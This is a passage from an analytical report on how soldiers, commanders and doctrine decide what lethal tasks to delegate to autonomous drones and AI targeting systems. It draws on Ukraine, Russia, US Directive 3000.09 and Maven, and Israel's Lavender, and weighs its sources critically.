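The way a survey describes an autonomous weapon can affect answers more than whether the respondent is in the military. In Horowitz's 2016 study of Americans, opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 per cent when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and working better than remotely operated ones. Wording affects military respondents too. Twenty-seven of the Australian trainees were reluctant to deploy with a "robot" even if a human operator controlled every function. Their army already used vehicles with remotely controlled gun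 turrets, and Galliott and Wyatt doubt that any of the 27 would have refused to serve with those vehicles.

### From the questionnaire to the exercise

Nobody in these surveys and experiments was under fire or had orders to use the machine. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey leaves out the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis. The West Point cadets could accept or reject the advice, but the Army had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues recognise that if an army's procedures call for more reliance on an algorithm than it deserves, soldiers' individual good judgement may not prevent the error.

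The Armaments Center has tried to study trust while soldiers use real equipment. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, ranging from a tabletop war game to live fire. In one, researchers followed 11 members of a platoon who flew an armed drone. The soldiers filled in questionnaires before and after training, and again after larger and larger mock battles. The researchers also walked with the troops and recorded what they said and did, because a soldier who claims to trust a drone may still aim a rifle in the same direction.

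The machines sometimes failed, so some distrust would have been reasonable. One live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it managed to align its sights and finish a practice round.

The questionnaire had faults as well. It asked soldiers, among other things, to choose between the AI and a human comrade for jobs such as covering fire. Mezzacappa and colleagues analysed the answers and found that the questions did not all measure the same attitude. Some were about whether the device followed the plan, others about whether it seemed dangerous or how it compared with a soldier. This was partly because of confusing wording, but soldiers may also judge these things separately. A platoon could, for example, trust a drone to reach the right field but not to choose whom to attack there.

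## What are front-line units in Ukraine willing to hand over to machines?

By late 2026, Ukrainian crews let software fly much of a drone's route, steer the final dive and point out vehicles on a screen. In the strikes that reporters have followed most closely, a person still picks the target. Crews have to decide how far to trust armed drones while the enemy jams their radios and hunts them, unlike the American soldiers Mezzacappa and colleagues watched try out such drones in mock battles.

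### How the drone units formed

Ukraine's armed forces had no formal drone operator job when the full-scale war began in 2022. Molloy (2026) calls the period up to mid-2024 the "hobbyist era" in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. One soldier told her that his childhood hobby had become "a primary means of destroying infantry and equipment".

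Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) describes nine experienced pilots at a flying competition in May 2026. American drone pilots had often come from fighters and felt demoted, but none of these nine biographies includes a career in crewed aircraft. An artillery unit had handed a former welder a cheap Chinese Mavic drone and ordered him to learn to fly it. A machine gunner took up drones after a medical board judged him unfit for the infantry. "We had to teach ourselves everything," said a trader with the call sign Slava, who had never seen a drone before the war. He used money from his business to form a volunteer drone unit in 2023.

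Some of the people who fly the drones also make them. Slava now runs five training centres and pays for them by building drones. Another of the nine pilots tested and upgraded equipment in the field before he joined a manufacturer in 2025. Crews also alter their own drones to cope with jamming and weather, so a complaint about a drone can quickly lead to a change. According to Molloy, new versions appear within weeks.

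Senior officers were slower to take small attack drones seriously. Early in the war, units relied heavily on volunteers and donations for FPV (first-person-view) drones, which pilots fly using video goggles. Molloy recalls that early assessments treated uncrewed systems as a passing or supplementary tool. Front-line demand overcame these doubts, partly because artillery shells ran short and FPV drones could do some of the same work. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, and the armed forces had created a separate branch for uncrewed systems. In the US Air Force, by contrast, generals obtained the Predator and then ordered reluctant pilots to fly it.

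Commanders also hesitated over fibre-optic drones, which the enemy cannot jam because they trail a thin glass cable instead of using a radio link. Russian forces were using them effectively from mid-2024. A year later, Ukraine's government was still hurrying to catch up, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Leaders' doubts may explain only part of that delay, since Ukraine's drone industry was also short of money and production capacity.

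### Getting there

Crews hand over navigation most readily. In March 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that a unit could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. It published the estimate in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* after dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

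The estimate is rough. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which is right only if about 20 per cent of strikes succeeded before. If only 10 per cent did, the gain would be at least sevenfold. The figure covers the final approach as well as the journey, and some of the people CSIS interviewed sell these systems. A Ukrainian manufacturer was less positive in May 2025, saying that machine vision was still "raw" and worked only moderately well on the small quadcopters that front-line units use most, though terminal guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones that fly further.

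A newer figure also shows a gain, though a smaller one. Maksym Savanevskyi of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says that a module that locks on to a target makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. He sells such a module, and his figure covers only the effect of the lock-on.

By 2026, many of the drones that strike up to 200 kilometres behind the front no longer needed satellite navigation. According to the defence ministry's description in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), a camera films roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and a computer matches the footage with satellite pictures stored before launch. In November 2026, Ukrinform's *Міноборони та Brave1 масштабують технологію групового керування дронами, стійку до РЕБ* reported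 that the ministry was also expanding the use of a jam-resistant system for controlling drones in groups.

Lasar's Group, a unit that flies heavy bomber drones, uses route-planning software to save its pilots' time. Its targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, and the flight takes more than 25 minutes each way. A large raid used to require a pilot for every aircraft, but now one pilot can handle up to five bombers, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up its strike. The pilots hand the tedious flight to software but still direct the attack themselves. The American drone pilots in Byrnes's survey similarly wanted software to do their routine circling.

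Autonomous functions appeal to units because soldiers are scarce and the training is shorter. CSIS reports that a recruit can learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in between thirty minutes and a day. The former welder, who now brings young pilots into his brigade, thinks it takes about 90 days of combat flying to make a decent pilot, but that covers more than using the autonomous functions. The nine pilots mostly credited success to tactics, teamwork and knowledge of electronics, and much less to quick reflexes, so software that holds a course takes away little that they are proud of.

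### The last few hundred metres

Both armies have used terminal guidance for several years, with uneven results. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In 2025 a Ukrainian developer said his quadcopters had trouble following moving targets.

*Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (Euromaidan Press, September 2025) reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Ten months later, Okunev watched a crew attack Russian transport with a Hornet drone that kept its lock even when a driver sped up or swerved (*How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, 2026). The technology had improved, but the Hornet is also a different and better-built aircraft than the small drones that had struggled.

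Fibre-optic drones are the main alternative to terminal guidance, and their popularity suggests that jamming does not always force soldiers to delegate control to machines. The cable gives the pilot a clear picture and full control until impact. Russian developers turned to fibre while machine vision was still immature, and in 2025 a Ukrainian company commander said that his side was concentrating on it too. Both armies urgently needed to defeat jamming, and fibre met much of that need without any delegation. But the cable has disadvantages, and one pilot cannot use it to run many attacks at once.

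Cost also limits what units use. Andrii Chulyk, head of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, estimates that a pilot-flown night FPV drone with automatic lock-on costs about $700, while one that could find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. His company argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simple ones on hard missions, but a unit that loses drones every day may still prefer the cheap ones.

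### Finding the target on the screen

Target-recognition software marks and labels objects in the video, for example as a truck or a tank. CSIS reported in 2025 that such systems recognised targets at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. The manufacturer who called machine vision "raw" said that the cameras on FPV drones were not good enough for recognition at 500 metres. Both may be right, because recognition depends heavily on the camera. A vehicle that fills only a few pixels gives the software little detail to identify it by, and cameras that capture more detail are expensive.

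*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Euromaidan Press article based on more than a dozen interviews, cites an anonymous officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces who was unimpressed by software his service had tested on the battlefield. The service had trained it on plenty of footage of Russian tanks, but it often missed things that human pilots could spot. The officer thought better models were only a matter of time, so his distrust was based on the test results rather than algorithm aversion.

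Russian crews have also painted trucks with black and white zebra stripes, hoping to stop the software from recognising them. A Hornet operator with the call sign Malina told Okunev that the Russians "should definitely keep doing it". He would be unlikely to let the Russians know if the paint worked, so his joke is weak evidence either way.

The software's task is easier in the air. The Fourth Law makes a module that scans the sky for Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The company says the module detects them at twice the range of the human eye and marks them to guide the pilot of an interceptor drone. Savanevskyi expected Ukrainian companies to field fully automatic interceptors by the end of 2026. A Shahed has nobody aboard, so a mistake in the air is less likely to kill someone than a mistake on a road. The Cipher Brief makes the same argument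 for interceptors that navies made for Phalanx, that waiting for a human to approve every shot in a mass attack may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

### Who chooses the Hornet's targets?

The Hornet is the best test of whether Ukrainian crews have let machines choose targets, because they use so many Hornets. It is a cheap foam aircraft with a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms, made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) quotes a defence source who said in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, or over a hundred a day. The source said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

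Several reports from mid-2026 suggest that the Hornet attacks without human approval. *L'Ukraine utilise des drones Hornet dotés d'IA pour mener des frappes* calls the strikes fully autonomous in its headline. Rozouvan cites a Janes reference work that credits the drone with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". Ukraine's defence ministry said that onboard computers take over navigation and targeting once its medium-range AI drones reach an assigned area, and it did not mention human confirmation. In *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, published on Russian state television's website, Feshchuk (2026) quotes a drone designer who claimed that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to code and that the drone could hit a bus full of children. He offered no evidence, and Russia has an obvious interest in making such claims.

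The most detailed accounts contradict them. Okunev spent several days with a successful Hornet crew from Omega, a Ukrainian special forces unit. He describes an operator who sees a vehicle on the video, places a cursor over it and gives a "confirm" command, after which the drone steers itself to impact. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which relies partly on Russian examinations of wreckage, also concludes that the software shows the operator what kinds of targets it has found and the operator decides which one to attack. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a source close to the manufacturer as saying that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. The source was talking about the Bumblebee, a smaller drone, but described this as the company's general position.

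Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "autonomous". Okunev writes that the Hornet handles detection, guidance and impact in fully automated modes, and only later describes the operator's confirmation. A reader who stopped halfway would think nobody chose the target. A Russian security source told the news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones flew "autonomously", but he meant that they followed pre-programmed routes.

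In ordinary use, the Hornet combines target recognition with terminal guidance, and a person picks the target. Shumlianskyi reports that Hornets sometimes switched targets and attacked infantry, possibly because an operator changed his mind or because the software did something unexpected. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that when journalists asked about the AI's role, the manufacturer declined to comment on how the drone is piloted and the Ukrainian army did not reply. Outsiders cannot rule out a setting that skips human confirmation of the target.

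The Hornet has also reduced how much thought crews give each target. Crews with scarcer and more expensive Ukrainian drones spent days planning a launch and checking the target. Hornet crews patrol Russian supply roads on a "free hunt", pick vehicles as they appear, and have the next drone ready when the last one strikes. Malina recalled days when stopping to eat felt like wasted time. A tired operator who confirms one truck after another still chooses every target, but has much less time to notice if a vehicle is a bus rather than a truck.

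### Attacks that nobody approved

Ukraine may have let drones attack without human control once, in a 2024 attack near Bakhmut. The only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said that crews programmed the drones before launch and had no link to them afterwards. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators had to fly other drones over the area to see what the attack had hit. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy has a professional interest in the technology, but he had little reason to invent something that embarrasses his government.

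Ukraine's defence ministry currently forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The article adds that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. A crew that switched off the verification step would therefore break the ministry's rules, but no fuller doctrine defines the limits.

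The evidence for Russian use is stronger. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module inside. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable. According to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the investigators think soldiers program an approximate destination, such as a petrol station. When the drone arrives, they think, its software looks for objects such as propane tanks and steers towards one without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module the best evidence so far that Russia was experimenting with AI in this way.

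The investigators are a party to the war, and a drone that crashed into a wall doesn't prove that its software had chosen a target. But the find is consistent with earlier observations. In May 2025, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day in test groups of two to six. The drones were apparently V2Us that chose their own targets.

### Robots in the assault

Ukrainian units have welcomed ground robots, which take over journeys on which soldiers get killed. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. Some vehicles cleared mines and others fired machine guns. In 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position and that the soldiers in it had surrendered. The Decoder (2026) points out that such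 attacks can be unmanned without being autonomous. At Lyptsi, people steered every robot by remote control.

Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports that ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The total includes supply runs and the evacuation of wounded soldiers. Soldiers don't want to keep these jobs, just as bomb-disposal technicians were glad to send a robot to the bomb in their place.

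The robots' autonomy is growing much more slowly than their number. Oleh Fedoryshyn of the manufacturer DevDroid compares the task to Tesla's autopilot, which took ten years to make work even with marked roads. DevDroid's robots cross short stretches on their own where the radio link fails, and then an operator takes over again. Yevhen Lesin of the 412th Nemesis brigade, a drone unit, warns against autonomy for its own sake. His example is launching interceptors automatically from ground robots, which causes technical problems and needs more people instead of fewer.

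### Points for hits

Since 2024 the government has given drone units points for strikes that officials verify from video the units upload. Units can spend the points on drones and other equipment in a state-run online shop, so successful units get more drones. The system also lets front-line crews make some of the purchasing decisions that ministries usually make, and manufacturers learn quickly which products crews want.

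The points awarded for each type of target affect what crews attack. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points. The government raised the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six, and later doubled it. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, said that the number of enemy soldiers killed doubled within a month of the first increase. He was promoting his own programme, and the number of drones was growing at the same time, so the points cannot account for the whole rise. Still, crews with a limited supply of drones have good reason to choose targets by their point value, so officials far from the front influence the choice of target before any software does.

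Points also encourage a culture of counting. In April 2026 Omega ranked first in the armed forces for hits at a certain distance behind the front. One of the pilots at the May competition put his total at more than 500 Russian soldiers. Some soldiers have complained that units compete for credit over the same hit or waste drones on disabled vehicles. Work that earns few points is most at risk of neglect, though a crew that watches a road all night may protect more infantry than one that burns a truck.

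The points system could either encourage or discourage delegation. Terminal guidance produces more hits, which earns a unit more points. But the unit needs video to claim them, and a drone that has cut its link sends none. After the attack near Bakhmut, someone had to fly over to check the result. Unless a second drone films the result, the system favours attacks that a person can watch.

### What pilots say about killing

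Kyiv Post asked all nine pilots how they felt about the soldiers they had killed and how they slept. All said they slept well. Several said a Russian soldier became a legitimate target by setting foot in Ukraine. "I don't like killing," said Artem, who had flown at least 1,000 missions, but he thought of each attack as preventing one on his comrades. Another pilot admitted to "some pleasure" in a hit.

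These answers differ sharply from the private diaries of American drone crews, who wrote of shame and doubt. The Ukrainians are defending their own country, often within range of Russian weapons, so they have less reason to feel that the fight is unfair. One had fled his home town when the Russians took it. But they were also stars at an official competition speaking to a reporter, and they may have hidden some feelings, as the American diarists did from their colleagues. In RBC-Ukraine's *'No mission worth senseless loss of lives'*, the commander of a strike drone unit says that the first successful strike brings a rush of emotion because it saves fellow soldiers, and that the work gradually becomes routine.

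None of the nine said he wanted or feared a machine doing the killing for him. When the reporter asked one of them what technical advances he needed, he said he needed more drones.

Trust in automation seems to come from using it. Ziat, who flies Hornets with Malina, said they at first treated the drone as "just another piece of kit". Their attitude changed in training, and combat confirmed the change. Their deputy commander says the unit now achieves as many successful strikes in a day as it used to in a week, though he partly credits better tactics, intelligence and experience.

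### Why crews keep the choice

Technical doubt is the best-documented reason. The officer whose software missed tanks had tested it. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Jack said that nobody had yet solved the reliability and identification problems. Such doubts should fade as the software improves, since crews widely adopted terminal guidance once it worked.

Units have a related fear of hitting their own troops, which better software removes more slowly. A program that is right nine times in ten may be good enough where every vehicle is Russian, but intolerable where Ukrainian troops are nearby. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, which makes them harder to tell apart. Bondar said in 2025 that all branches of Ukraine's forces distrusted the technology because of false positives (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still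 call the shots*). Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons, especially if the weapons might hit their own side.

Crews have delegated more to machines deep behind Russian lines, where there are no Ukrainian units to hit, but Hornet operators still confirm each target there, so this fear can't be the whole explanation. The ministry's rule and the manufacturer's policy may be enough to explain why. There are also civilians on those roads, and decoys that would waste a drone. Forces News reports that the Hornet crosses the front without transmitting and sends pictures back once it is well past it. As long as that link works, confirming a target takes a few seconds, so crews give up very little by doing it. They would face a harder decision if Russia learned to jam the link.

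Moral reluctance is the hardest of the three to find in what operators say. Serhii Minaiev, who leads air defence in Zaporizhzhia, was plainly disturbed that machines were making decisions to attack, but he was talking about a Russian weapon that had killed people in his city. Kokhanovskyy described the Bakhmut test without apparent regret. Some crews may well share Corporal Varga's feeling that a person should look first. But as with gas and submarines, little suggests that this feeling alone would stop them from using an effective weapon they needed. To find out, researchers would have to ask crews whether they would still want to confirm each target if the software made fewer mistakes than they did.

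### Russian crews

Much less is known about what Russian operators think. Most of the evidence comes from wreckage, intercepted footage and official announcements, which show what a drone can do but not how its crew feels about it. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said in spring 2026 that Russian operators still had to determine the target before the drone could pursue it. That describes most Russian drones, even if the V2U is an exception.

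Russian drone units also relied heavily on volunteers, but the Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that the Kremlin was bringing volunteer developers under central control, stopping some groups from visiting the front and restricting their fundraising. A training and production centre that the defence ministry had set up at a volunteer battalion's base reportedly produced cheap drones that Ukraine could easily jam. Central control makes it easier to produce a successful design in huge numbers, as Russia did with fibre-optic drones, but it gives crews less say in what they receive.

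A drone sent to a petrol station in a Ukrainian city cannot hit Russian troops by mistake, so whoever launches it has little to fear from a false positive. Ukrainian crews who search for targets near their own trenches risk hitting their own infantry. The V2U and the Zaporizhzhia drone are therefore poor evidence that Russian soldiers have fewer scruples about autonomy than Ukrainian soldiers. A fair comparison would need Russian and Ukrainian crews using similar drones at similar distances from their own infantry.

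## How do doctrine and habits of command decide what is delegated?

Ukrainian Hornet crews confirm each target partly because their defence ministry requires a person to verify it. That rule binds all crews, whether or not they have thought about the ethics of autonomous weapons. Doctrine can turn the attitudes of a few influential people into permissions or prohibitions for everyone else, mainly through rules for opening fire, approval levels, training and the treatment of people who make mistakes.

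### How an attitude becomes a permission

Rules of engagement tell troops what they may attack and under what conditions. In Corporal Varga's army, a company commander may permit the drones' self-directed mode where there are no civilians. A general who dislikes that mode can limit its use without banning it by reserving the decision for a brigade commander who is hard to reach, because a platoon under attack will seldom wait for the answer. A general who likes the mode can let a sergeant decide, even though the drone and the law are the same.

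Training affects how soldiers use the permissions they are given. The US Army was satisfied when its Patriot crews performed drills smoothly. An army that failed trainees for missing a wrong label on the screen would produce different operators. But training standards change slowly. According to Steckler, the US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the final version in 2025. Officers will probably find it harder to agree on when a soldier should doubt a computer than on how to test fitness.

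Officers also notice what happens to colleagues after an error. If a commander loses his job when a drone kills a civilian, but not when an enemy tank gets through because he kept the drone on its cautious setting, most of his colleagues will choose the cautious setting. Steckler warns that American promotions reward officers for avoiding failure. The same incentive could encourage delegation if following the software became the safer choice for their careers, because an officer who wrongly overrules a machine bears the blame alone.

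### Trusting juniors, or keeping decisions at the top

Forces that practise mission command leave the method to subordinates, while others keep decisions near the top and expect juniors to carry out a plan. Either habit could make a force more or less suited to autonomous weapons.

An officer used to mission command already relies on people he cannot see to choose their own methods. He may find it natural to give a drone an area, a time limit and a kind of target, then leave it alone. Junior leaders in such a force can also switch autonomy on as soon as jamming starts. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order and depart from the order when it no longer serves that purpose. A drone looking for armoured vehicles may not detect that their crews are surrendering. An officer who takes the principle seriously could refuse to treat the drone as a subordinate,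 and a sergeant who is free to choose her methods may decide not to use it.

A general who doesn't trust his lieutenants to act alone may trust software even less, and want a video link to every weapon so that headquarters can approve each strike. Or he may prefer software because it follows the limits headquarters programmed and will not desert. Autonomy would then spread as a way to move decisions from junior officers to a few senior ones, who would set the limits for thousands of weapons.

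Researchers could test these predictions by looking at who sets a weapon's limits and who can switch on its autonomous mode. The evidence so far favours neither style of command. Russia, which has brought its drone developers under central control, and Ukraine, whose drone units grew out of improvisation, have both reportedly used drones that chose their own targets.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

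The United States has published unusually detailed rules for autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and is meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

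The directive makes senior officials review a proposed autonomous weapon before development starts and again before units receive it, but it does not require a human in the loop. The review was already "incredibly rigorous" before the 2023 revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attack, such as Phalanx, are exempt from it. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on the notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The directive does not bind the CIA, a gap noted in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

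The directive also requires that operators have understandable controls and adequate training and doctrine, but it leaves the services to write that doctrine. Two units could therefore have quite different habits of supervising the same approved weapon and both comply.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the review process restricts autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security infers from the directive that the military has not authorised any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.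 If the reviews have not rejected any weapons, the cautious settings on American drones must have another cause.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Almost two weeks after the deadline, Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, still described the 2023 text as the Pentagon's rule, which suggests that the Pentagon had not published a replacement by then.

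Trump's national security AI memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but keeps commanders responsible for how their units use AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that it places accountability in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on the uses and limits of AI within 120 days. A commander who must answer for a machine's mistakes has good reason to supervise it closely, but only if he can refuse to use it without harming his career.

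Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon out of concern that it was moving too fast to protect its own troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by software that recommends targets, and warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precise. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft law under which operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. Such a register might have warned the Patriot crews of 2003 about misclassified aircraft. But the draft assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's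 operational testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### Speed, Maven and the war with Iran

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 requires more of units than the directive does. It calls for an "AI-first" force and tells the services to redesign their work around AI rather than just adding software to existing procedures. One of its projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to look for new ways of fighting. The pressure for speed predates Hegseth. Oliverio notes that the Pentagon's 2023 strategy sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

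Hegseth also instructed the department on 9 January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence but said that current models were "simply not reliable enough". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the military is not publicly known to use Claude inside such weapons. The military does use Claude in the Maven targeting system.

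Maven increased the number of targets that American staffs could process. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, as saying that computer vision had raised the number from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, and Steckler writes that Maven sped up the targeting.

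That is an average of about 340 strikes a day, far below 5,000. The larger figure is the number of targets the system and its staff could process in a day, not the number of attacks. It also doesn't measure how carefully people reviewed each target. A hundred people working twelve-hour shifts could spend about 14 minutes on each of 5,000 targets, while ten people would have less than a minute and a half. Steckler's account doesn't include the number of reviewers or the time they took.

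At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, warned that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time, and said that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Her warning was general and did not describe how Maven's users worked. A deadly strike on an Iranian school had already drawn attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting, but out-of-date intelligence or a careless officer can also put a school on a target list.

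Directive 3000.09 is of limited help here because it governs weapons, and Maven is not one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House bill that would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software as a weapon system. This would better match how staffs work, since an officer who picks from a computer's list has already let software narrow the choice.

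Steckler finds that, despite the faster targeting, the huge bombing campaign struggled to produce good strategic results. He compares it with Vietnam, where counts of sorties and bombs were a notoriously poor measure of success. A staff that has to show progress can easily count targets, which gives it a reason to approve more of them.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

*"Lavender"* (2024), an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, gives a much more detailed account of how Israeli intelligence officers checked targets in Gaza, based on interviews with six of them. They said that a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. A second system, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and a third, the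 Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

By their account, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right roughly nine times in ten. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on a target and had "zero added-value as a human" except to stamp his approval. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups did not use women as fighters.

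At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate from the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target is legitimate. The two sides disagree about what the software did, but they may disagree less about the written rule, since an army can require an independent examination of every target even if some officers spend only 20 seconds on it.

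The officers spoke anonymously, and they may have wanted to shift blame to their superiors or to a machine. But they described killings they had taken part in, and they agreed on much of the procedure. Their account is strong enough to take seriously, though it doesn't establish how every unit worked.

On either account, a person approved the attacks, so Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and the army had decided to accept that error rate, so automation bias alone does not explain their behaviour.

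In earlier wars, the officers said, the Israeli army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior militants, and it took much longer to investigate each one. Many officers gave up this habit of checking within weeks, so habit is a poor explanation for the brief checks. A culture of trusting software, like the one Hawley found among Patriot crews, might have made the change easier, but it cannot explain why the change happened when it did.

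Pressure to produce targets explains more. Abraham's sources recalled superiors shouting at them to bring more targets. The army had long tried to produce them faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the Gospel had found 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas analysts used to produce about 50 a year in Gaza. Some of the officers also spoke of a wish for revenge after Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023.

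Orders explain the change best, because they determined what an officer could do with a name. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier wars with Hamas, many strikes went ahead only if officers expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. The order moved the decision down the ranks and raised the limit on civilian risk. The superiors who gave such orders were probably responding to the same pressure and anger as everyone else, but without the orders an angry analyst could not have approved most of those strikes.

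The army's treatment of errors fits this explanation. After Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in April 2024, the army dismissed two officers within days for breaking its rules. But an officer who approved a wrong name from Lavender's list had followed the rules, at least as Abraham's sources describe them. One source said that even if you aren't sure the machine is right, "you know that statistically it's fine".

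### Distrust in the Chinese military

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders in its units. Its newspapers are blunt about officers' weaknesses. Dennis Blasko, a former American army attaché in Beijing, collected their complaints in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). One of these complaints, summed up in the slogan "five incapables", is that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or cope with the unexpected.

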